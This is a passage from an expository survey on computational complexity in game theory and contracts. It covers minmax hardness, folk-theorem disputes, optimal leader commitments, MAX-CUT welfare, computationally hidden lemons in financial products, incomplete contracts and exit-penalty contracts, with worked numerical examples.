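$$\max_p \sum_a p(a) \sum_i u_i(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \ge v_i \;\text{ for every player } i,$$

where the probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. This is a linear program, since the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. In the base game, the solution is the familiar lottery with a sum of $8\tfrac23$.

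A linear program also yields a proof that no better deal exists, like the inequality that established this limit for the base game. Even if the table is long, there is a best deal that mixes at most $n+1$ outcomes, where $n$ is the number of players.

The program takes the minmax values $v_i$ as given. With two players, a separate linear program can compute each value, because punishing an opponent as harshly as possible is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With more players, the difficulty of computing these values depends on whether the punishers can coordinate.

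### Punishers who can't coordinate

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that with three or more players, it is NP-hard even to approximate a minmax value closely if the punishers randomise independently. The proof builds a game out of a colouring puzzle. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are connected, and the puzzle is to decide whether three colours are enough to give every two connected nodes different colours.

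In the game, players 1 and 2 want to punish player 3. Each of them names a node and a colour. At the same time, player 3 picks one of the two players and guesses which node that player will name. He gets 1 if he guesses correctly or if the other two contradict each other, by giving one node two colours or two connected nodes the same colour. Otherwise he gets 0.

If four nodes are connected in a square, three colours are enough to give connected nodes different colours. The punishers can agree on such a colouring in advance, and then each picks a node at random and names its colour. They never contradict each other, and player 3 gets 1/4. If all four nodes are connected to each other, three colours are not enough. The punishers must then either risk a contradiction or name some nodes more often than others, and player 3 can always get at least 13/48. For large graphs, calculating player 3's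 minmax value precisely enough would also solve the three-colouring problem, which is NP-hard.

The problem disappears if the punishers can share a random draw that player 3 can't see. They draw a node, and both name it in red. They never contradict each other, and player 3 gets 1/4 on either graph. In general, punishers who share randomness act as a single opponent of the deviator $j$. They choose a lottery $q$ over their joint actions, and the harshest one solves

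$$\min_{q,\,w} \; w \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a_{-j}} q(a_{-j})\,u_j(a_j, a_{-j}) \le w \;\text{ for every action } a_j,$$

which is again a linear program.

Even players who can't coordinate may not need the exact minmax value. Any punishment works if it leaves a deviator no better off than under the agreement, so the exact value matters only if the deal gives some player a payoff close to it, as the deal worth $8\tfrac23$ does for player 2.

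### A dispute about repeated games

Borgs and colleagues were mainly interested in infinitely repeated games, where folk theorems allow many equilibria. Finding one is easy in two-player games, but they show that in three-player games it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game played once, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The result also covers approximate equilibria.

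Their proof adds a third player, the kibitzer, to any two-player game. While the other two choose their actions, the kibitzer picks one of those players and suggests a different action. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. These are the only payoffs, so they add up to 0, and since each of the three can secure 0 on average, each gets exactly 0 in equilibrium. But the kibitzer could profit in any round in which one of the other two could have done better, so those two must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round. The minmax values are easy to calculate because they are all 0, but it is hard to find independent actions that hold the kibitzer to 0.

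Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. If limits on computation matter, they argue, these limits should apply to players who deviate as well. They also let players remember the results of earlier computations, which allows punishers to coordinate by encryption:

1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
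2. If somebody deviates, the others spend some rounds exchanging messages through their moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. They publish encryption keys, and one of them sends the others a secret random number.
3. From then on, the punishers use that number to generate a shared sequence of apparently random choices, which tells each of them what to play. The deviator has seen every message but can't decode the number in polynomial time.

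Linear programs supply both the agreed behaviour and the punishments, so computing the whole strategy takes polynomial time. If secure public-key encryption exists, the strategy is an approximate equilibrium for a fixed number of sufficiently patient players. This is compatible with the result of Borgs and colleagues, because a deviator in their model has unlimited computing power and could break the encryption. Halpern and colleagues also give a version in which the punishers have no reason to abandon the punishment. It limits how long each punishment lasts and replaces the keys regularly.

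In a program game, the punishers can't write the secret number into their programs, because the deviator's program could read it there. The punishers need a shared source of randomness that the deviator's program can't access.

### The best equilibrium without commitments

Binding commitments can make the players' calculations easier. Without them, an agreement has to be a Nash equilibrium of the base game, or somebody will break it. Gilboa and Zemel proved that, even with two players and a complete payoff table, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a given payoff. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best equilibrium's welfare, however small.

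The proof turns a formula with $n$ variables into a two-player game. Each player can set one variable to true or false, and both get $n-1$ if their choices don't contradict each other. Other actions let a player exploit an opponent who neglects some variable or whose choices don't satisfy the formula. A safe action gives both players a tiny payoff $\varepsilon$ if both take it. If some assignment satisfies the formula, there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly over the choices in that assignment. If none does, the only equilibrium is for both to play safe. With ten variables and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, the best equilibrium has a welfare of 18 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.002 if it isn't, so finding that welfare requires determining whether the formula is satisfiable.

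Conditional commitments make this game easy. Both players can submit a program that sets the first variable to true if the two programs' texts match and plays safe if they don't. Each then gets 9, while a player who deviates gets at most 0.001. The total of 18 is the highest in the table, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Without commitments, this agreement would fail because either player could gain 1 by exploiting the fact that the other neglects the remaining variables.

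Gilboa and Zemel found that the calculation also becomes easy if a mediator can privately recommend an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by ignoring theirs, and a linear program finds the best such equilibrium. But because players can disobey, the mediator can't always achieve what commitments can. In the base game, for example, both programmers would ignore any recommendation to cooperate.

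### A good deal that is hard to find

A linear program is of little use if the payoff table has $10^{30}$ rows, so large games need a shorter description. Suppose each player occupies a node of a graph, chooses left or right, and earns 1 for every neighbour who chooses the other side. A list of the connections then describes the whole game.

Every connection between the two sides gives a payoff of 1 to the player at each end, so welfare is twice the number of these connections. Maximising welfare therefore means finding the division with the most connections between its sides. This is the MAX-CUT problem, which was on Richard Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. Randomising over several divisions doesn't make the problem easier, because their average welfare can't exceed that of the best one.

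A player with $d$ neighbours can secure $d/2$ on average by tossing a coin. If all the neighbours toss coins, the player can't get more than that, so $d/2$ is the player's minmax value. Everyone gets at least this much in a division with maximal welfare, because moving a player with fewer than half of their neighbours on the other side would increase the number of connections between the sides. The best outcome is therefore individually rational, and the folk theorem applies to it. Each player can submit a program that takes its assigned side if the texts match and tosses a coin otherwise.

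In a ring of five, each player has two neighbours and a minmax value of 1. If players 1, 3 and 5 go left and players 2 and 4 go right, the only neighbours on the same side are players 5 and 1. Those two get 1 each and the other three get 2 each, so welfare is 8. This is the maximum, because left and right can't alternate all the way round a ring with an odd number of players.

This outcome is an excellent equilibrium even without commitments, since nobody gains by moving alone. But on a large graph, rational players with limited computing power may be unable to find it, even if they know every connection and can enforce any agreement.

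One reply is that the players could settle for a nearly optimal deal. They could start from any division and let players switch sides one at a time, each only when switching raises their own payoff. Each switch adds at least one connection between the sides, so the process soon ends. Everyone then has at least half of their neighbours on the other side, so welfare is at least half of the maximum. It can be exactly half, as when eight players in a ring get stuck with two on the left, two on the right, two on the left and two on the right. Each gets 1 and can't gain by switching alone, but each would get 2 if the sides alternated around the ring.

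In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method, a polynomial-time algorithm that uses random choices and, on average, achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum on any graph. The players can then switch sides one at a time as before, which only increases welfare and ensures that everyone gets at least their minmax value. Johan Håstad later proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the maximum, about 94%, is NP-hard. Some graphs are much easier. For example, a polynomial-time method finds the best division of any graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines.

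Not every game allows a good approximation, though. Suppose each player sets one variable in a formula to true or false, and everyone gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If the formula is satisfiable, the best outcome gives every player the highest payoff in the game, so it is individually rational. But a fast method that always found a deal worth even 1% of the maximum would be a fast way to find satisfying assignments.

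In other large games, the hard part is finding the threat. Borgs and colleagues describe drivers who each choose a route through a network, where a road delays everyone on it if two or more drivers use it. Deciding whether the others can block every route available to one driver is as hard as satisfiability. Shared randomness doesn't help, because if the others can't block every route at once, each combination of routes they might draw leaves some route unblocked, and the driver can sometimes get through by choosing a route at random.

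Threats are easier to compute when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Halpern and colleagues extend their result to graphs in which each player has at most a fixed number of neighbours, because punishing a player then involves only those neighbours. Their method finds an equilibrium in these games, but not necessarily the best one, and MAX-CUT remains NP-hard even when no player has more than three neighbours.

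### The best commitment for a leader

Sometimes one player, the leader, commits first and the others respond. The leader wants the commitment that is best for herself, which may not be the best for the group. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders who can commit both to their own action and to payments that depend on the outcome. They give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

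| | Follower: left | Follower: middle | Follower: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader: bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays bottom, the follower plays middle, and she gets 0. She would like him to play left. If she commits to playing top with probability 1/3, middle becomes less attractive to him, and if she also promises to pay him 1 when the outcome is bottom and left, he is indifferent among his three actions. Assuming he then chooses the one she prefers, she gets 1/3 and he gets 2/3. No other commitment gives her more, and she needs both the randomising and the payment. But the sum of their payoffs falls from 2 to 1, because she plays an action that is bad for her a third of the time to reduce what she has to pay him.

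Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out how hard it is to find the leader's best commitment when the payoff table is written out and nobody has private information:

| Players and commitments | Leader commits to a definite action | Leader commits to a randomised action |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Three or more, only the leader commits | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Three, who commit in turn | polynomial time | NP-hard |
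| Any number, leader can also send private signals | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The calculation is simple when there are two players and the leader commits to a definite action. For each outcome, she works out the smallest payment that would make the follower choose it, then picks the outcome that leaves her the most after the payment. With more followers, her commitment creates a new game among them, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they play the Nash equilibrium she likes best. Her problem is then NP-hard, even if she has only one action and chooses only the payments. Private signals make it easy because the followers then play a correlated equilibrium, so a linear program can solve the problem.

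Even with only two players, finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard, with or without signals, if the follower knows something about his own preferences that the leader doesn't.

### Commitments that others can only partly observe

A leader often commits by building a reputation. An attacker may watch an airport for weeks and learn how often guards patrol each entrance, but never see what happens behind closed doors. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups that look the same from outside. She can build a reputation for how often she uses each group, but within a group she will always do what suits her best. In his example, the leader chooses a row:

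| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader: b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader: d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower can't observe anything in advance, the leader plays a, which is best for her whatever he does. He plays B, and she gets 2. If he can observe everything, she can become known for playing a and b equally often. He is then willing to play A, and she gets 6.5.

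Now suppose that he can't tell a from b, or c from d. She can't build a reputation for playing b, because she would secretly play a instead. The best she can do is play a half the time and d half the time, while he plays A and B half the time each. This gives her 3.5 overall. She has no reason to replace d with c, since both give her 2.5. The sum of their payoffs is 3 without observation, 4 with partial observation and 7 with full observation.

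Linear programs can find the leader's best commitment in any two-player game if the follower fully observes it. If the follower observes nothing, the problem becomes finding the leader's favourite Nash equilibrium, which is NP-hard. Conitzer proves that finding the best commitment is still NP-hard when each action looks like only one other to the follower. Partial transparency can therefore make a good commitment harder to find, as well as less valuable. A linear program works again if a trusted mediator sends both players private signals and later reveals the leader's signal, so that the follower can check whether the leader chose from the right group of look-alike actions.

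### Commitments in turn

Deciding whether commitments would change a game's outcome can also be hard. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider players who commit one after another, each to an irrevocable rule that can depend on the later players' rules. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, make such commitments possible in practice.

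In their simplest example, player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. Player 1 can then destroy both players. Without commitments he never would, so player 2 keeps the coin. If he can first bind himself to destroy them both unless he gets the coin, she hands it over. The sum of their payoffs is the same in both cases.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if such commitments leave its subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs the same, whatever order the players commit in. A polynomial-time method can test this for two-player games in which the players see every earlier move. It works backwards from the end of the game, recording which outcomes the first player to commit could bring about. When player 2 chooses between two branches, player 1 can steer her towards an outcome in one branch if he can threaten an outcome she likes less in the other. In the coin game, he can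 bring about every outcome except mutual destruction.

The test is NP-hard for three players who don't see every move, even if only one of them can commit. It becomes PSPACE-hard when there is no limit on the number of players. Each player who commits has to consider how the next player will respond, and that player has to consider the one after. The number of possible rules also grows exponentially with the size of the game.

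Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and find that only one is resilient. In the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, which costs the buyer a deposit. They also prove that if a game is resilient when a given number of players can commit, it is resilient when fewer can. A designer who has checked an escrow scheme with all players able to commit therefore doesn't need to check smaller groups.

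## When the context itself is hard to compute

Even players who have found a good deal and bound themselves to it may not know what it requires of them. Suppose the two programmers agree to drop their plan for a product built on a free software library if the library has a serious flaw, and otherwise to build it. Both can download every line of the library, so neither has private information. But checking for a flaw could take months, and until someone does that work, they don't know whether the agreement requires them to build.

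The players' commitment has the form "do $a$ in context $x$ and $b$ in context $y$". The code determines which context they are in, but it may be that neither player can tell which one it is, or that only the player who can analyse the code with little computation can. In large games the best deal can be hard to find even if the players know every payoff, but here computation is an obstacle with only one decision and two contexts.

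### Who pays for the answer

The numbers in this example are invented. The project needs both programmers. If the library is sound, each gains 3, and if it is flawed, each loses 4. The two contexts are equally likely, and dropping the project pays nothing. If they go ahead without knowing the context, each expects

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3 - \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = -\tfrac12,$$

so they drop the project. If they knew the context, they would go ahead only with a sound library, and each would expect 1.5. Knowing the context is therefore worth 3 to the pair.

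Now suppose analysing the library costs 2. If one player did it, the pair would gain 1 in total. But if player 1 does it and bears the cost alone, he ends up with −0.5, while player 2 gets 1.5. Player 2 would lose the same amount if she did the analysis, so neither does it.

If player 1 can prove whether the library is sound, player 2 could buy the answer from him. The certificate he sells her might be a formal proof that the library is sound, or an input that makes it fail. Suppose she can check either kind for 0.1. They commit to a deal in which she pays 1 for a valid certificate, and they build only if it shows that the library is sound.

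| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn the context for free | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Nobody analyses the library | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 analyses it without payment | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Player 2 pays 1 for a certificate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Any payment between 0.5 and 1.4 would leave both better off than dropping the project. The commitment now depends on whether a valid certificate arrives, which both can check with little computation.

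Without certificates, player 2 would have to pay for an unsupported report. Player 1 could skip the analysis, report a flaw and keep the payment, which gives him 1 instead of 0.5. She expects this and doesn't pay, so they drop the project.

A guarantee can replace the certificate if a court can see how the project turns out. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 a fee of 2 if the project succeeds, and he pays her 1 if it fails. If he analyses the library first, he expects $\tfrac12(3+2) - 2 = 0.5$. If he goes ahead blindly, he expects $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 - \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 0$. So he does the analysis, and she also expects 0.5 without checking anything. This works only if the outcome reveals the context and he can afford to pay.

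Sometimes only one of the two answers has a short proof. A single crash proves that a library is flawed, but proving it sound may be very hard. The programmers can still reach a workable arrangement because player 1 shares the losses. Player 2 could promise to pay him 2 if he proves a flaw, and otherwise follow his decision. He wouldn't hide a flaw that would cost him 4, and he would lose on average by going ahead without checking the library. If he had no stake in the project, she couldn't take his silence as evidence that the library is sound.

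### Welfare with and without computing costs

There are two reasonable standards for judging the sum of 0.9. One is the welfare the players could reach if computing were free. The other subtracts the cost of computing from whatever they achieve. Let $m$ be a method for choosing actions from the public data, and $c(m)$ its average cost. The benchmarks are

$$W_{\text{free}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_a \sum_i u_i(a, x)\Bigr], \qquad W_{\text{net}} = \max_m \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i u_i(m(x), x)\Bigr] - c(m)\Bigr),$$

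where $x$ is the context. If a full analysis at a cost of 2 is the only way to learn anything about the library, the programmers' benchmarks are 3 and 1. The certificate deal falls 0.1 short of the net benchmark because player 2 has to check the proof.

If the analysis costs 4, the free benchmark is still 3, but the net benchmark falls to 0. Player 1 would need a payment of at least 2.5 to do the work, and player 2 would pay at most 1.4. So they skip the analysis and drop the project, which is the best they can do at that cost. If the analysis costs between 2.9 and 3, it is still worth slightly more than it costs, but checking the certificate uses up the difference.

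The net benchmark is more realistic, but players may not be able to work out what it requires. Choosing the best method is itself a computation, and the programmers may not know whether an analysis will take a week or a year until they are well into it. In Fortnow's model, payoffs shrink as programs run, so welfare is also measured net of computation.

### When public data inform only one side

Suppose player 1 wrote part of the library, so analysing it would lower his payoff by only 0.2, while it would still lower player 2's by 2. In the joint project his advantage does no harm, because he does the analysis for his own benefit and she can follow his decision.

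But suppose he is selling the library instead. He earns 0.4 if she goes ahead, and she alone gains 3 if the library is sound or loses 4 if it isn't. He would call it sound in either context, so she learns nothing from his word. She would expect to lose 0.5 by going ahead, and he couldn't cover that loss even by giving her his whole 0.4, so she declines. When the library is sound, the pair misses a gain of 3.4. This resembles the failed bicycle sale, but here disclosing private facts can't help, because she already has all the code and needs a proof that it is sound.

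Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, study this problem in markets for securities. They imagine a security whose contract contains a 1,000-digit number. Only the number's maker can factor it in practice, as with the product of primes that Kalai and colleagues mention. The security pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller who made the number can estimate what the security is worth, but a bank can't, even if it has read every word of the contract.

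Nobody trades securities like that, but Arora and colleagues show that a similar problem can arise with bundles of loans like those at the centre of the 2007–09 financial crisis. In their model, the seller holds many classes of loans. On average, half the loans in an ordinary class default, while all the loans in a "lemon" class do. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many there are. The seller packages the loans into products that pay a fixed amount unless too many of their loans default. Everyone can see which loans are in each product.

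For example, suppose each product contains 100 loans and pays nothing if more than 65 default. Without lemons, a product fails less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of all the loans are lemons. If the seller puts ten in every product, each product fails slightly more than 1% of the time. If the seller instead puts 30 in a third of the products and none in the rest, the products with lemons fail about 45% of the time, which raises the average failure rate to about 15%.

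Arora and colleagues call the loaded products a booby trap. Buyers can't spot the lemons directly, but they could look for a group of products that draw unusually often on the same classes. With unlimited computing power, a buyer could check every possible set of classes and rule out a trap, because honest random packaging almost never produces one. Real buyers would have to solve the hidden dense subgraph problem, for which nobody knows a fast method, so they have to price every product as if there were a trap.

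The next table shows how much the lemons can cost buyers, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. There are $N$ classes, of which $n$ are lemons on average, and $M$ products with $D$ loans each.

| What the seller offers | Buyers can detect traps | Buyers can't detect traps |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $n$ | $n$ |
| Products that pay all or nothing | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
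| Products that lose value gradually past the threshold | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |

Arora and colleagues consider cases where $N$ is much larger than $M$ but much smaller than $M\sqrt{D}$. All-or-nothing products then protect buyers who can detect traps, but leave other buyers worse off than if they had bought the loans directly. Products that lose value gradually, which are closer to what banks sold, still protect buyers who can't detect traps, though less well than they protect buyers who can.

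Honest sellers are harmed too. In a numerical example with all-or-nothing products, a seller who needs cash loses about 2.3% of the portfolio's lemon-free value if buyers can rule out traps, and 8.5% if they can't. Selling the loans directly would cost the seller 6.2%, and selling nothing would cost 9%. Arora and colleagues chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of real losses.

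An honest seller can't easily prove that there is no trap. A trap is easy to point out once found, but computer scientists doubt that its absence has a short proof. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove tampering even after the loans have defaulted, so a guarantee that depends on such proof would also fail. Arora and colleagues suggest redesigning the products so that a seller would have to rig many more loans to affect the payout. Known algorithms could then detect the rigging. They have such a design only for their simplified setting.

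Their results depend on an unproven assumption about the hardness of the subgraph problem, which they state in nearly the strongest form consistent with current knowledge. Better algorithms would reduce the losses. They also say the theory may be hard to test on historical data, since firms' trades have no public record. The model shows that such losses are possible in a transparent market, but not that they contributed to the crisis.

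Limits on computing can also be useful. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes a game in which player 1 seals one of two choices in an envelope and player 2 guesses which. He then opens the envelope and wins if she is wrong. Without an envelope, he can send her an encrypted message that fits only one of the choices. She would decode it and win every time if she had unlimited computing power, but if she is limited to polynomial-time computations, she can do at most negligibly better than chance.

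In such games a player may have no best response, because for every program the player could use to attack the encryption, a slower one may succeed slightly more often. Halpern and colleagues therefore use approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another polynomial-time program. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of the game with envelopes has a corresponding approximate equilibrium in the encrypted game.

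Their model treats polynomial-time computing as free and excludes anything slower, so it doesn't cover a player deciding whether to pay 2 for an answer. Charging for computing can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that choosing at random costs slightly more than making a fixed choice in the envelope game. If player 2 guesses by tossing a fair coin, player 1 saves money by making a fixed choice. Player 2 would then always guess that choice, and player 1 would switch to the other. Whatever strategies they use, at least one of them can gain by changing.

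### Coarser conditions

The programmers could also replace the exact condition with a rough one. Suppose each can run a quick scan of the library for 0.2, and it gives the right answer 80% of the time in either context. Since both run the same scan on the same code, they get the same result. If they build whenever the library passes, each expects

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 3 - \tfrac12 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 4 - 0.2 = 0.6.$$

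Their payoffs add up to 1.2, more than the 0.9 from the certificate deal, and nobody has to pay or trust anyone. The total is 1.8 below what they could reach if computing were free, because the scan sometimes passes a flawed library and sometimes rejects a sound one. A scan that was right less than about 57% of the time would be useless even if it cost nothing.

Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, asked how much the parties lose because a contract has to be an algorithm. According to *Describability and Agency Problems*, it has to be one because a written contract is a finite text that must turn evidence into a definite instruction, such as a payment. Anderlini and Felli found that this requirement does not by itself make contracts incomplete. To get incomplete contracts, they also had to put a similar limit on how the parties choose their contract.

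The requirement does little harm because rough conditions can often come very close to exact ones. Suppose a payment is due if a measurement between 0 and 1 is above one third. A contract that uses only the measurement's first ten binary digits divides the range into 1,024 equal intervals and can go wrong only in the one that contains one third. If every value is equally likely, that happens less than 0.1% of the time. *Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (2000) starts from the same result and adds explicit costs for complex contracts.

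Some conditions are hard to approximate this way. Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Events*, use academic tenure as an example. A clear rule set in advance would save universities a great deal of committee work and reduce complaints of bias, but Al-Najjar and his coauthors know of no US research department that has one. Departments decide case by case, even though everyone involved may have a good idea of a candidate's chances.

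In their model, an endless list of yes-or-no features describes each state of the world, but a contract can mention only finitely many of them. They construct an event whose probability stays the same whatever finite set of features one learns about. Two risk-averse people would like to insure each other against this event. Both people know its probability, and a court can verify afterwards whether it happened. But since no condition they can write down helps to predict the event, they can do no better than to go without a contract.

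This extreme result depends on a model with a countable infinity of states, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and probabilities that don't add up in the standard way over infinitely many separate events. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that any model with the properties they want must have both features. With ordinary probabilities and a continuum of states, finite contracts can approximate the ideal one if small changes in the outcome have only small effects on the parties' utility.

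Rough conditions can also fail completely under ordinary probabilities, even in a finite example. Suppose a context is good if an even number of 30 features are present, and each feature is independently present half the time. Someone who knows whether each of 29 features is present still gives a good context a probability of one half. A contract that omits even one feature therefore can't tell good contexts from bad ones better than chance, although a very short program can count all 30.

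Most rules cannot be written as a short program. A table that lists the right action for every combination of 30 features needs about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes. There are far more possible tables than short programs, so fewer than one in a thousand of these rules can be written as a program even ten bits shorter than its table.

Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, disputes how much this matters. He argues that if risk-averse parties can foresee the probabilities of their possible payoffs, they can reach the same welfare without describing the physical states in advance as with a full description, even if they are free to renegotiate. A common method is to have each party report afterwards what happened, under rules that make honest reporting an equilibrium. Al-Najjar and colleagues regard such reports as the parties' only hope of making a contract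 depend on an undescribable event.

However, people can report only what they have found out. A tenure committee can read a candidate's work and report its judgement, but the programmers would have nothing to report about a library that neither has analysed. Maskin's argument therefore applies to contexts that are hard to describe in advance but easy to recognise later, not to those that remain hard to compute.

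### Renegotiation when there are many possible trades

Complexity can also make a contract useless if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate it. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on preparations that will make a later trade with a buyer worth 10 more. If they bargain only after the supplier has spent the money, and split the gain equally, the supplier receives 5. So the supplier doesn't prepare, and the pair misses out on a net gain of 4. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A contract signed in advance could protect the supplier, but it would have to specify the right trade.

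Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, considers $n$ possible trades, of which only one will turn out to be efficient. The parties can't prevent later renegotiation. As $n$ grows, the outcome under any long-term contract, even one whose terms depend on messages the parties send later, approaches what they would get by waiting to contract until they knew which trade was efficient. Segal extends the result to a broader set of cases where trades are costly to describe both before and after the parties know which is efficient.

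*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* finds that the result depends on how renegotiation works. It models renegotiation as bargaining that can go on indefinitely, in a setting that includes Segal's. A simple contract, in which one party sets the terms and the other has a permanent option to trade on them, then generally has an efficient equilibrium. But the contract doesn't guarantee efficiency, because there are several equilibria and the players must coordinate on the right one.

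In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, Lyon and Rasmusen (2001) find that a related model by Oliver Hart and John Moore implicitly lets one player extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. Without that assumption, a contract that gives the buyer an option to purchase can reach the best possible outcome however complex the setting is. *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts* points out that results like Segal's come from very structured settings with many constraints.

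Segal's result therefore doesn't apply directly to commitment games in which players can bind themselves not to renegotiate. The players would still have to identify the efficient trade when it came time to trade, which might require a costly computation.

### Leaving for a penalty

Sandholm and Lesser (2001) note in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that the parties to a contract may not foresee every relevant event, that the number of combinations of events can grow very large, and that a party may lie about something only it can see. They propose contracts that don't mention the context and that either party can leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Each party can then decide whether to stay based on what it learns later.

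Letting firms leave a contract for a penalty can save computation. If ten firms bid for a job under binding contracts, all ten may need to calculate their costs carefully before they bid. If they can leave for a penalty, they can bid on rough estimates, and only the winner has to do the careful calculation. If the winner then leaves, the next firm can take over.

Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which player 1 needs a task done and player 2 can do it. Both expect outside offers. His is equally likely to cost him any amount from 0 to 100, and hers is equally likely to pay her any amount from 0 to 110. He expects to pay 50 elsewhere and she expects to earn 55, so no fixed price suits both. But suppose they agree on 52.5, and he can leave by paying her 30 or she can leave by paying him 20, with her deciding first. He leaves if his outside offer is below 22.5, and she leaves if hers is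 above about 87. His expected cost falls to 45.8, and her expected income rises to 61.7.

Their payoffs then add up to 15.9 on average, compared with 5 if they make no contract. If each knew the other's offer, and they always chose the better arrangement for the pair, the sum would be about 20.2. They fall short of this partly because each would rather let the other leave and pay the penalty. If player 2 has an outside offer of 80, she would get 60 after paying to leave, which is more than the contract price. But there is a 22.5% chance player 1 will leave instead, which would give her 110. Staying is therefore worth about 65 to her on average, and the contract often survives when both would do better if she left.

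Despite this, Sandholm and Lesser prove that when the parties decide in turn and their outside offers meet mild conditions, for any binding contract there is a contract with penalties that gives both parties a higher expected payoff. They assume that both parties are risk-neutral and know how likely the outside offers are.

An exit clause doesn't solve the programmers' original problem. Suppose both sign up to the joint project, and either can leave for a penalty $p$. If player 1 analyses the library at a cost of 2 and leaves when he finds a flaw, he expects $-0.5 - p/2$. This is no better than the $-0.5$ he gets by going ahead without the analysis, so he won't do it whatever the penalty. If the analysis cost only 1, he would expect $0.5 - p/2$, and any penalty below 1 would make the analysis worth doing.
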